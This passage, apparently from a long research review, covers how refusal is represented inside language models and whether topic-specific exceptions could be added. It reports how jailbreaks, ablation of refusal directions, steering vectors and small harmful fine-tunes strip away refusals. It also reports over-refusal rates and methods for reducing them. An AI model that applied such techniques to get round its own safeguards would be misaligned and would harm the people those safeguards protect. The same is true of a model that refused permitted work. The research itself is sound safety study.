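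So the topic can still be read at the same token as refusal. The average AUROC for the topic was already 0.903 after the first of 28 layers, which suggests that much of the signal comes from vocabulary, because one layer of attention can do little more than copy information about individual words. The word "sorry" became the model's top prediction only at the 23rd or 24th layer, so a gate would have many layers to combine the topic with other information.

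These results don't cover everything the security firm needs. The ten categories include violence, privacy and weapons but neither malware nor fraud, and the classifier was not meant to identify who was asking. An AUROC of 0.889 also means that about one time in nine, a prompt without harassment scores higher than one with it. A gate built on such a signal would block some harmless prompts and let some harmful ones through.

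### Why readable information may go unused

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a successful probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the concept it was trained to detect, and that later layers may never use what it found.

Llorente-Saguer found an example of the first problem. In one common set of harmful prompts, every prompt ends with a full stop, while the harmless prompts that researchers often compare it with mostly have no final punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything, but subtler cues are harder to find. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise warns that high scores on familiar kinds of prompts often reflect surface cues in wording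 or structure.

A little algebra shows how the second problem can arise. Suppose a probe measures the topic as tᵀx, and the model computes its refusal score as aᵀx. Moving the activation a distance k along t gives

aᵀ(x + kt) = aᵀx + k(aᵀt)

If a and t are at right angles, aᵀt is zero, so the refusal score doesn't change even if the probe's reading changes a lot. In a real model, later layers can combine the two again, as they did with Park and colleagues' residuals. So neither the angle at a single layer nor a good probe can show whether the model uses the topic.

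Experiments have found this difference in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations that represented the objects, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that in language models, many of the features a probe relied on had little influence on the behavior it predicted, though some mattered to both the probe and the behavior.

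The harm direction that a probe finds depends on which tokens the researcher measures. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer extracted one harm direction from the whole prompt and another from the last token, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. The two were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3). Removing the last-token direction lowered the AUROC for detecting harm at the last token by 0.19 to 0.40, but hardly affected how well harm could be detected from the whole prompt. Llorente-Saguer concludes that it can't be determined from these measurements whether the two directions are separate features or two views of one feature.

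The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Park and colleagues are therefore better evidence than the probes, because they show that changing the harm signal affects later layers. But they still don't show everything a permission would require. Park and colleagues had to steer Qwen more than twice as strongly as the other models to get much effect, and a model may respond differently to a large artificial change than to an ordinary request. The ten-category result comes only from a probe. It shows that topic information is available in Qwen2.5-7B when the model forms a refusal, but not whether a permission could make the model act on that information.

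### Training that ties harm to refusal

The gap between a model's harm and refusal signals is a weakness that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals, can exploit. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how jailbreaks do this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama model, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, others did the reverse, and some suppressed both. In many cases the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, too late to prevent the answer.

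A permission that acts after the model judges harm but before it decides to refuse would put the model in the same state as the first of these attacks, high on the harm direction and low on the refusal direction. The difference is that the firm is authorised, which neither direction measures.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method meant to close the gap. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at a marker token after the instruction and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, training minimises

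L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which penalises the model whenever either value falls below a margin m. For a harmless prompt it minimises

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which penalises any positive value of either. Similar terms apply while the model writes its reply, and other parts of the training preserve its answers to harmless prompts and teach it to refuse harmful ones.

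The method cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2% in the Llama model and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Over-refusal did not rise overall. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the Llama model's refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Its general knowledge score barely changed. The method helped least against an attack that disguises requests as code, where the success rate in the Llama model fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, because those prompts produced almost no harm signal for the training to use.

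Chua and colleagues did not test permissions, but their loss does not allow for one that lowers the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal high. For illustration, suppose m = 0.5 and the firm's exploit request has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, so the model detects the harm but answers anyway. If the developer labels the request harmful, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. If the developer labels it harmless, the loss is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and training lowers both signals. A third kind of example, with a high harm signal and a low refusal signal as its target, would preserve this behavior, but it would also teach the model that the combination HARC tries to eliminate is sometimes acceptable.

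A permission could still act earlier, by making the model represent the firm's request as harmless. HARC changed the relation between the two directions mainly from layers 25 to 28 of the Llama model onward, and left earlier layers almost unchanged. But if an impostor triggered such a permission, a detector such as Latent Guard would have no harm signal to read.

Chua and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a HARC model to comply with roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break the coupling. They attribute this to HARC altering only a small part of the residual stream, a change that further training can easily reverse. A developer who added the firm's permission by fine-tuning on a few hundred exploit requests might therefore undo the protection for fraud and weapons too.

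## Do different kinds of refusal share one switch?

If a permission acts after the model has judged a request harmful, it has to act on refusal itself, and it could weaken every other refusal that works the same way. Chat models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a user asks about a picture the model can't see, leaves out half the question, or asks about the model's childhood. Depending on what different refusals have in common, a permission for exploit code might loosen only refusals of other crimes, or also refusals unrelated to harm.

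### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of prompts that a model should decline, drawn from four public test sets. Some categories contained harmful requests, such as for hate speech or help with a crime. Others contained prompts that asked for something the model can't do, treated it as a person, or were too vague to answer. For each category, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts from the category and 32 harmless ones. They did this in the models Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

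Repeated samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with cosines above 0.95. Directions for different categories were much further apart. Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but their full results for Gemma vary more. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, while another pair has a cosine slightly below zero. Directions for the seven safety-related categories are the most similar to each other, and 17 of their 21 pairs have a cosine above 0.6.

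By the earlier rule for overlapping directions, ablating the crime direction would remove 84% of an activation along the hate speech direction, but only 17% of one along the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person. The security firm's developer needs to keep exploit code and fraud apart, but the study would count both as crimes, so it has no separate directions for them.

The directions also seem to depend more on the reason for refusing than on the subject of the request. Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as requests for things a model can't do, keeping the subject the same, and rebuilt the direction from the new prompts. When they steered Gemma along the rebuilt direction, refusals that cited the model's own limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites they tried had no such effect.

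### Steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each of the 11 directions and scored it on the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group whichever direction they added. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of everything.

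At that strength, however, the models refused almost every prompt, so differences between the directions could hardly show. At 30% of that strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts, depending on the direction, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% and was highest with the direction for unqualified professional advice. So the directions are not interchangeable at moderate strengths, though all still raised refusals broadly.

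The directions differ more clearly in how the model words its refusals. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for prompts that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Steering it along the crime direction instead made it reply that stealing is wrong.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested the effect of adding a harm direction when Gemma-2-9B was asked to reveal its system prompt. The model already refused these requests, usually by describing itself as a language model. Adding the harm direction raised the frequency of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With a random direction of the same size, the frequency was between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused most of the requests after the harm direction was added, but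 it gave the wrong reason.

### Removing one direction at a time

Joad and colleagues also ablated each direction in turn and counted how many refused prompts, from all 11 categories, the model no longer refused. In their main results, ablating the direction for a single category reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals. Ablating a direction they describe as an equal mix of all the categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. They take this as evidence of a shared core.

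The appendix of the same paper gives a less tidy picture. These are its figures for the share of refusals reversed:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Strongest single category | 91.8% | 39.8% | 14.1% |
| General safety category | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Equal mix of categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
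| Direction reported as the mix in the main results | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In the last row, the Qwen figures use a direction derived from 32 harmful prompts in a single dataset, WildGuardMix, and the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five samples from a more selective mix. None of these figures come from an equal mix, which did much worse on average. In Qwen, the equal mix's results ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on which prompts were sampled.

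The safety direction raises a similar problem. Joad and colleagues write that removing it nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests but leaves many other refusals in place. Yet the direction for the general safety category reversed at most 14.1% of refusals. Their claim comes from a separate test, which used 47 prompts per category that should be refused and a safety direction whose source they don't specify. With that direction removed, the models still refused 0% to 11% of prompts in four harm categories, including crime and hate speech, and 11% to 49% of prompts that were unclear, asked for something beyond their abilities or addressed them as a person.

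The general safety direction for Qwen and the direction that reversed 87.1% of refusals both came from WildGuardMix. Two sets of 32 harmful prompts from the same dataset therefore gave results of 12.5% and 87.1%. If removing one category's direction has little effect on other categories, it is therefore risky to conclude that the category has its own mechanism. The direction may have missed much of what the categories share.

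The separate test is better evidence, because one direction removed nearly all refusals in several harm categories at once. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' results across the ten JailbreakBench categories. Refusals of harmful requests appear to share a component that other refusals depend on less. Requests for exploit code and for help with fraud are both in the harmful group, so a permission that weakened the shared component would probably affect refusals of both.

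Over-refusal also differs from the refusal of harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues found that in Gemma, the directions for refused harmless prompts and refused harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that over-refusal directions vary with the task the user sets, and that adjusting for the task reduced over-refusal more precisely than global ablation.

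### Sparse autoencoders and the shared core

A difference in means gives one direction but doesn't show what it is made of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a latent or feature, zⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many latents, so most z values are zero for any given token. The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for Gemma-2-9B has about 16,000 latents, of which roughly 91 are active at a time.

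Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, and the labels can be unreliable. In the study by Joad and colleagues, a language model labelled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" on one set of prompts, but as requests to translate or transcribe attached media on another. The effect of changing a latent is better evidence of its role than its label is.

For each of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 latents in Gemma that best distinguished harmful prompts the model refused from harmless ones it answered. They report that about 880 latents, which they call a shared core, appeared on all 11 lists. A smaller number appeared on only one or a few lists, and these tended to match particular topics or styles of refusal.

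The core must be smaller than 880, because some pairs of categories share only 731 to 787 latents in the paper's own comparison of the lists. The length of the lists may also inflate the overlap. So few latents are active at once that a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish the two groups of prompts.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller core and tested its effects. Among features selected for their influence on refusal, seven in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B were common to all seven categories of harm studied. Suppressing these common features made the models answer harmful requests more often than suppressing a category's own features did, even within that category. This is direct evidence that refusals of different harms share a causal component, though the search was limited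 to features resembling the refusal direction and may have missed others.

Removing features can also reduce one kind of refusal while leaving another mostly intact. In Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova removed the 250 features most associated with harmful requests. The model then refused 55% of harmful requests, down from 100%, but still refused every question about its system prompt or similar matters. When they instead removed the 250 features associated with those questions, the model refused 35% of the questions and still refused 95% of harmful requests.

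The test used at most 20 prompts per category. The second result overstates the change in behavior, since most of the lost refusals became evasive answers instead of real ones. When the researchers removed the harm features at a later layer, the model also became more compliant on questions about itself. In this model, the two kinds of refusal were easier to separate in the middle layers than near the output.

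### Several directions that all cause refusal

All the directions so far came from comparing prompts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal. A direction qualified if adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them, with little effect on answers to harmless requests. They found not just separate directions but whole regions of them, which they call concept cones:

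r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The basis vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other, and every mixture r of them should control refusal. In a two-dimensional cone, for example, b₁, b₂ and 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ should all work. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

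Directions at right angles at one layer can still affect each other in later layers, as the topic-specific harm signals did. When the researchers ablated one refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, a second direction at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, and ablating the second also weakened the first.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other at any measured layer. Because the condition covers later layers, it also accounts for effects that pass through nonlinear parts of the network.

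The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition. They searched for them one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the standard direction and of those already found. Each new direction tended to remove fewer refusals than the last, though still more than a random vector. This may be because the optimisation gets harder as the requirements accumulate, or because a model has only a few such directions. Removing several directions at once had a larger effect, and in Gemma 2 2B four of them together removed more refusals than the standard direction.

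Refusal therefore depends on more than one direction, but this doesn't give the developer a separate switch for each topic. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that control refusal in general and measured their effect across JailbreakBench as a whole. Removing more of these directions suppressed refusal more often, but the experiments don't show that any one of them controls refusal for a particular topic. The researchers also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more specialised ones.

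### Refusals that don't depend on the direction alone

In reasoning models, the written reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses. In the steering experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues reversed 39% of refusals with the original reasoning in place and 94% with new reasoning. Steering reversed 70% with no reasoning at all, so the original reasoning had been counteracting the steering. When they turned steering off but inserted reasoning written under it, the model complied with 48% of the requests it had refused, about half the effect of steering with new reasoning.

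Reblitz-Richardson reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, too, the model's reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply. A permission that changes such a model's activations might therefore fail if the reasoning still gives grounds to refuse. Yang and colleagues noticed that ethical objections were prominent in the original reasoning and absent from the steered version, but they did not test which parts of the reasoning matter, for example by removing the objections to see whether the model would comply.

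Training can also make refusal less dependent on the direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a method called DeepRefusal, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from part of its activations. At each layer and token, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − QM r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Q is drawn once for each layer and M for each token at that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the direction is ablated only when both are 1. At p = 0.5, the setting the researchers preferred, this happens in about a quarter of cases. Because the direction is sometimes missing, the model has to learn other ways to produce a refusal.

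Before this training, ablating the refusal direction made Llama-3-8B comply with 92.5% of harmful requests. Afterwards, the model complied with 0.2%, even though the researchers computed a new direction from the retrained model. Gemma-7B's compliance rate fell from 78.9% to zero. Llama-2-7B's fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%, so its refusals still relied partly on a single direction.

More ablation during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, over-refusal rose from 20.0% with no ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. Ordinary refusal training without the method's other additions gave 39.5%, so over-refusal at p = 0.5 was higher than with no ablation but lower than with ordinary training.

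Exceptions may be harder to add to a model trained this way, because a permission would have to overcome several routes to refusal at once. But a change that accidentally weakens one route should do less damage to refusals elsewhere. There is no direct evidence for either effect. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study, so the method's success against ablation doesn't show that refusals of fraud would survive fine-tuning on exploit code.

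### What controls the shared component

Steering adds the same vector whatever the request is about, so it predictably raises refusals for all kinds of requests. This doesn't show that the model's own inputs to the component are equally insensitive to the subject.

Reblitz-Richardson's measurements are consistent with a narrow component that receives richer inputs. In four models, activations at the token just before the reply varied along the equivalent of only about 9 to 15 dimensions, compared with more than 33 at tokens in the request itself for the three models with a reported figure. Information about the request has to pass through this bottleneck to affect the decision there, although the model could combine topic and context earlier. But a model may not use all the detail it has, since Reblitz-Richardson also found evidence that refusal in OLMo-3 relies mainly on a narrow harm signal.

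Yeo and colleagues set the features specific to each category of harm to negative values. Averaged over the seven categories, this reduced activity in the shared refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The shared features therefore get much of their input from signals about particular harms, which agrees with the earlier evidence that different topics have separate harm signals.

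Training can also add separate controls for different categories of refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to produce a special token for each category when they refuse. Suppressing one category's token reduced refusals in that category. The categories included unsupported and incomplete requests, and some of their prompts overlapped, so the paper shows more clearly that training can separate reasons for refusing than that it can separate topics such as exploit code and fraud.

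Even a clean topic signal may be too weak to make a permission work. In Llama, suppressing the harm features specific to a category halved the activity of the shared features but rarely got the model to answer. In the earlier example, halving the firm's cyber score would lower it from 4 to 2, which is exactly the threshold, so a small change in wording could decide whether the firm gets its code.

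## Can refusals on one topic be lifted while the others stay?

Researchers have lifted refusals on one topic by changing a model's activations as it runs, without retraining it. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) did this for questions about Chinese politics, which Qwen models usually decline to answer. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering cut the refusal rate on 340 sensitive political prompts from 92.35% to 23.82%. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the same number as before.

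The method was less selective in two models with 4 billion parameters. In the one that writes out its reasoning, political refusals fell from 81.47% to 34.71%, but refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 98% to 78%. In the other, an ordinary chat model, political refusals fell from 89.12% to 32.65% and refusals of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 55%.

García-Ferrero and colleagues steered every prompt the same way, regardless of its topic or who was asking. The exception stayed local in the large model only because the vector affected political refusals much more than refusals of harmful prompts.

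They defined refusal broadly, using a second language model that classified propaganda, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. Some of what the steering removed was therefore evasion, which may work differently inside the model from an explicit refusal.

Political refusals may also have fallen too far. The researchers thought a rate of 30% to 40% would be reasonable, because some of the prompts touched on insurrection or serious crimes. The model refused 23.82%, about 20 fewer prompts than it would have at 30%.

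### How the successful vector differs

The simplest way to get a steering vector is the difference-in-means method described earlier. Here it compares sensitive political prompts that the model refused with other prompts that it answered. The two groups also differ in subject and wording, so the vector reflects those differences too.

The successful method, a weighted ridge estimate, adjusts the difference:

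v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_refused − μ_answered)

The two μ terms are the average activations of the two groups. Σ is the covariance matrix of the answered group, which gives how much its activations vary along each axis and how they vary together across axes. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The adjustment shrinks the difference along directions where answered prompts already vary widely.

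Suppose the difference is 4 along one axis and 2 along another, and the answered prompts have variances of 8 and 1 along those axes. If the axes vary independently and λ is negligible, the adjustment divides each difference by its variance, giving 0.5 and 2. The plain difference points mostly along the first axis, where a gap of 4 is not unusual, while the adjusted vector points mostly along the second. The weighted version also gives more influence to prompts that the judge model scored more confidently.

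The researchers tried four estimates on two sets of prompts. The narrow set contained 579 sensitive political prompts and 562 other questions about China. The broad set contained 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, programming and conversation. These are the refusal rates of the 80-billion-parameter model after steering:

| Estimate | Political, narrow set | Harmful, narrow set | Political, broad set | Harmful, broad set |
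|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 33.2% | 81% | 58.8% | 92% |
| Ridge | 27.1% | 82% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
| Weighted difference | 55.0% | 91% | 33.7% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge | 47.4% | 90% | 23.8% | 99% |

All the vectors except the weighted ridge estimate from the broad set show a trade-off between removing political refusals and keeping refusals of harmful prompts. Of the other seven, three brought political refusals below 35% but left refusals of harmful prompts at 81% to 84%. The remaining four kept refusals of harmful prompts at 87% to 92% but removed fewer political refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the broad set supplied enough borderline prompts for the weighted methods to find a neutral point between refusing and answering, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

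The successful vector, which was meant to lift refusals about Chinese politics, left refusals of harmful prompts in place but made the model worse at engineering. The model's score on the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell from 76.88% to 67.70%, the largest drop on that test for any of the eight vectors. Its philosophy score fell by about three points, while its scores on health questions and school mathematics hardly changed.

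### Does the model's size explain the result?

García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while the small ones compress them into similar representations. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in more than size. The large one is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, while the small ones use all of theirs.

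The number of layers steered also differed. An automatic search selected 16 layers in the large model, but only two in the small reasoning model and four in the small chat model. The search looked for settings that reduced political refusals and left answers to ordinary prompts nearly unchanged. It did not take refusals of harmful prompts into account, so other settings might have preserved more of them in the small models.

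Size also can't explain why the two small models' refusal rates on harmful prompts ended up 23 percentage points apart. Written reasoning might explain the gap, since Yang and colleagues found that it can sustain a refusal against steering, and the large model writes out its reasoning too. The choice of vector mattered about as much as the model. With the other seven vectors, the large model's refusals of harmful prompts fell to between 81% and 92%, not far above the small reasoning model's 78%.

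Other research on small models has found separate kinds of refusal, or separate signals related to refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a direction for political sensitivity with a direction for harmful content in five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. In four of them, the two directions were close to perpendicular at every layer measured. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the cosine similarity between them reached 0.93 in an early layer, but it was 0.16 in that layer with a more varied set of political prompts.

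Frank's directions come from comparing topics, not from comparing refusals with answers, so they aren't direct evidence that the refusals are separate. Small samples can also be unreliable. Frank's cosine for one model, Yi-1.5-9B, was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts but 0.06 with 120.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless questions under an instruction to refuse everything. One direction was enough to control the refusals of harmful requests in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but even five directions did not reliably control the instructed refusals. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) lifted refusals on a single dangerous topic while leaving other refusals in place, in models of 4 to 24 billion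 parameters. They found that topics were more entangled in the larger models.

Political refusals may be unusually easy to separate from other refusals. Many of the sensitive prompts are about history or government and have little in common with a request for help with fraud. The security firm's developer would instead have to separate exploit code from fraud, and refusals of both probably draw on the shared core that Joad and colleagues described. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not try to lift refusals in one harmful category while keeping them in the others.

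The test set was also small. If steering had lowered the true refusal rate for harmful prompts from 99% to 97%, a test of 100 prompts would still produce at least 99 refusals about one time in five. JailbreakBench has only ten prompts per category, too few to reveal a modest rise in compliance within a single category.

Lifting a refusal doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, 39% of the replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of the Tiananmen protests, and another 20% gave the wrong date. Three other models didn't substitute one event for another. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured whether their models answered, but didn't measure whether the answers were true. The security firm needs exploit code that works, so a test of its permission would have to check the code as well as count refusals.

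### Adding the vector instead of subtracting it

García-Ferrero and colleagues also used their best vector in reverse, to make the 80-billion-parameter model refuse political questions. They tested it on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, and on 100 general prompts. Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political questions. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on the general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. When they pushed the rate towards 100%, the model refused most of the general prompts too.

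The vector therefore isn't purely political. Adding enough of it makes the model refuse almost anything, and political questions reach the threshold first. Subtracting the vector may likewise have lowered the refusal scores of harmful prompts, and the 99% figure would still hold if few of them fell below the threshold. Most JailbreakBench prompts are openly harmful, so they may have started well above it, like the weapons request in the earlier worked example.

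The margin must be limited, since the other seven vectors did reduce refusals of the same prompts. Disguised harmful requests would make a better test because they start closer to the threshold. Researchers who study over-refusal have tried such requests.

### Removing false refusals

A developer would want to lift over-refusals, also called false refusals, for everyone, but refusals of harmful requests have to stay. For example, a model can explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process without checking who is asking.

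Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a separate vector for false refusals by taking the difference in mean activations between harmless prompts that look dangerous and ordinary harmless ones. When they ablated this vector in Llama-2-7B, the share of dangerous-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered in one test set rose from 14.8% to 100%. However, its compliance with harmful prompts also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%. The vector evidently contained much of what the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

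They then removed the overlap between the false-refusal vector w and the true-refusal vector v:

w′ = w − λv(vᵀw)

Here v has length one, and λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. At λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. Ablating w′ left compliance with harmful prompts at 3.1%, but the model now answered only 65.6% of the alarming harmless prompts. It refused the rest, apparently because those refusals depended on the part of the vector that the researchers had removed to protect refusals of harmful prompts.

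A lower λ lets the model answer more borderline requests. Llama-2-7B refused at λ = 1 when asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it offered help but warned that beheading might harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave ordinary instructions. Models also complied with more harmful prompts as λ fell, with compliance rising quickly in some models and slowly in Llama-2-13B.

The method also worked on other models, but with smaller gains. With w′ ablated, Llama-3-8B answered 47.6% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 27.3%. Its compliance with harmful prompts rose from 3.1% to 6.1%, or from about four to about eight of the 128 prompts.

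In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, task-adjusted steering cut over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B from 55% to zero, while ablating the general refusal direction cut it only to 25%. But task-adjusted steering also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of reducing over-refusal, including removing the overlap with true refusal, in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured safety as the share of replies that a classifier did not judge harmful, both on plain harmful requests and on similar requests preceded by jailbreak text. Removing the overlap lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety from 97% to 94% on plain requests and from 55% to 30% on jailbreak requests. In the other three models, safety rose slightly on plain requests but fell by 9 to 12 percentage points on jailbreak requests.

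All five methods reduced safety under jailbreaks in all four models, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations of one model. Harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, so pushing the model to answer harmless requests also made it answer many of the jailbreak requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests, so their vector might have the same weakness.

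### Gates added from outside

All these interventions apply the same change to every prompt, or at least to every prompt for a given task. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a check on the prompt itself. A condition vector c identifies a kind of prompt, such as requests for legal advice, and a behaviour vector v produces the desired response, such as refusal. The activation h becomes

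h′ = h + gαv

where α sets the strength. The gate g is 1 when the similarity between the activation and c is on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With g at 0, the model runs as usual.

The researchers first used this to make poorly protected models refuse more harmful requests, testing it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. Without the gate, the same behaviour vector also made the models refuse many harmless prompts.

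Lee and colleagues then built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes. They combined these into rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or legal opinions", or reversed a rule so that the model refused everything outside one subject. They also lifted refusals in a chosen category by subtracting the behaviour vector instead of adding it, which is closer to what a permission requires. But when they lifted refusals in some categories while adding them in others, the rules could interfere with each other, and the added refusals became less reliable.

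The gate worked best for categories unlike the others. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the remaining categories. A gate for exploit code would have the same difficulty with neighbouring subjects. It would also need a second condition to check the firm's authorisation, but Lee and colleagues tested only conditions about a request's subject.

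Their gate is software that uses the model's activations to determine when to change them. As with a probe, its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the topic signal. The possible gate that Frank studied in *How Alignment Routes* is an attention head inside the model. In Qwen3-8B, it focused on the sensitive word in political prompts and on punctuation in matched harmless ones. The head responds to the content of a request, and nothing suggests that it responds to who is asking.

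The developer can inspect an outside gate's threshold and switch the gate off. But the gate needs access to the model's activations, so a customer who can only send prompts to the model couldn't add one.

Later methods also mostly use gates to add refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several. AdaSteer varies steering strength according to both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and SafeSwitch turns on refusal when a monitor of the model's internal state detects danger. AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the input and is close to zero for harmless prompts. *ALTSTEER* itself steers the model to follow a refusal with a constructive alternative. In models that handle images and text, *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses steering to enforce an operator's limits on what the model may answer, because written instructions to refuse often failed in models with weak safety training.

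Mistakes are more serious when a gate lifts refusals than when it adds them. When a gate that adds refusals misses a harmful request, the model responds as it would have without the gate. But if the security firm's gate classifies a stranger as staff, the model writes exploit code that it would otherwise have refused to write.

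## Does training on an exception weaken refusal elsewhere?

A developer can also train an exception into the model's weights by fine-tuning it on the security firm's exploit requests, each paired with a helpful answer. This needs no gate and no access to activations after training. But if the examples don't include who is asking or why, they don't show where the exception ends, and the model may learn to refuse less in general.

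Whether training on an exception weakens refusal elsewhere depends heavily on what else is in the training data. Researchers have fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, on harmful answers alone, and on harmful answers combined with refusals, with widely different effects on refusal.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. They then tested the models on two sets of plain harmful requests and four sets with jailbreak text, counting a reply as compliance if it contained no stock refusal phrase. Average compliance rose from 6% to 61% in Llama-2-7B and rose similarly in the other two models.

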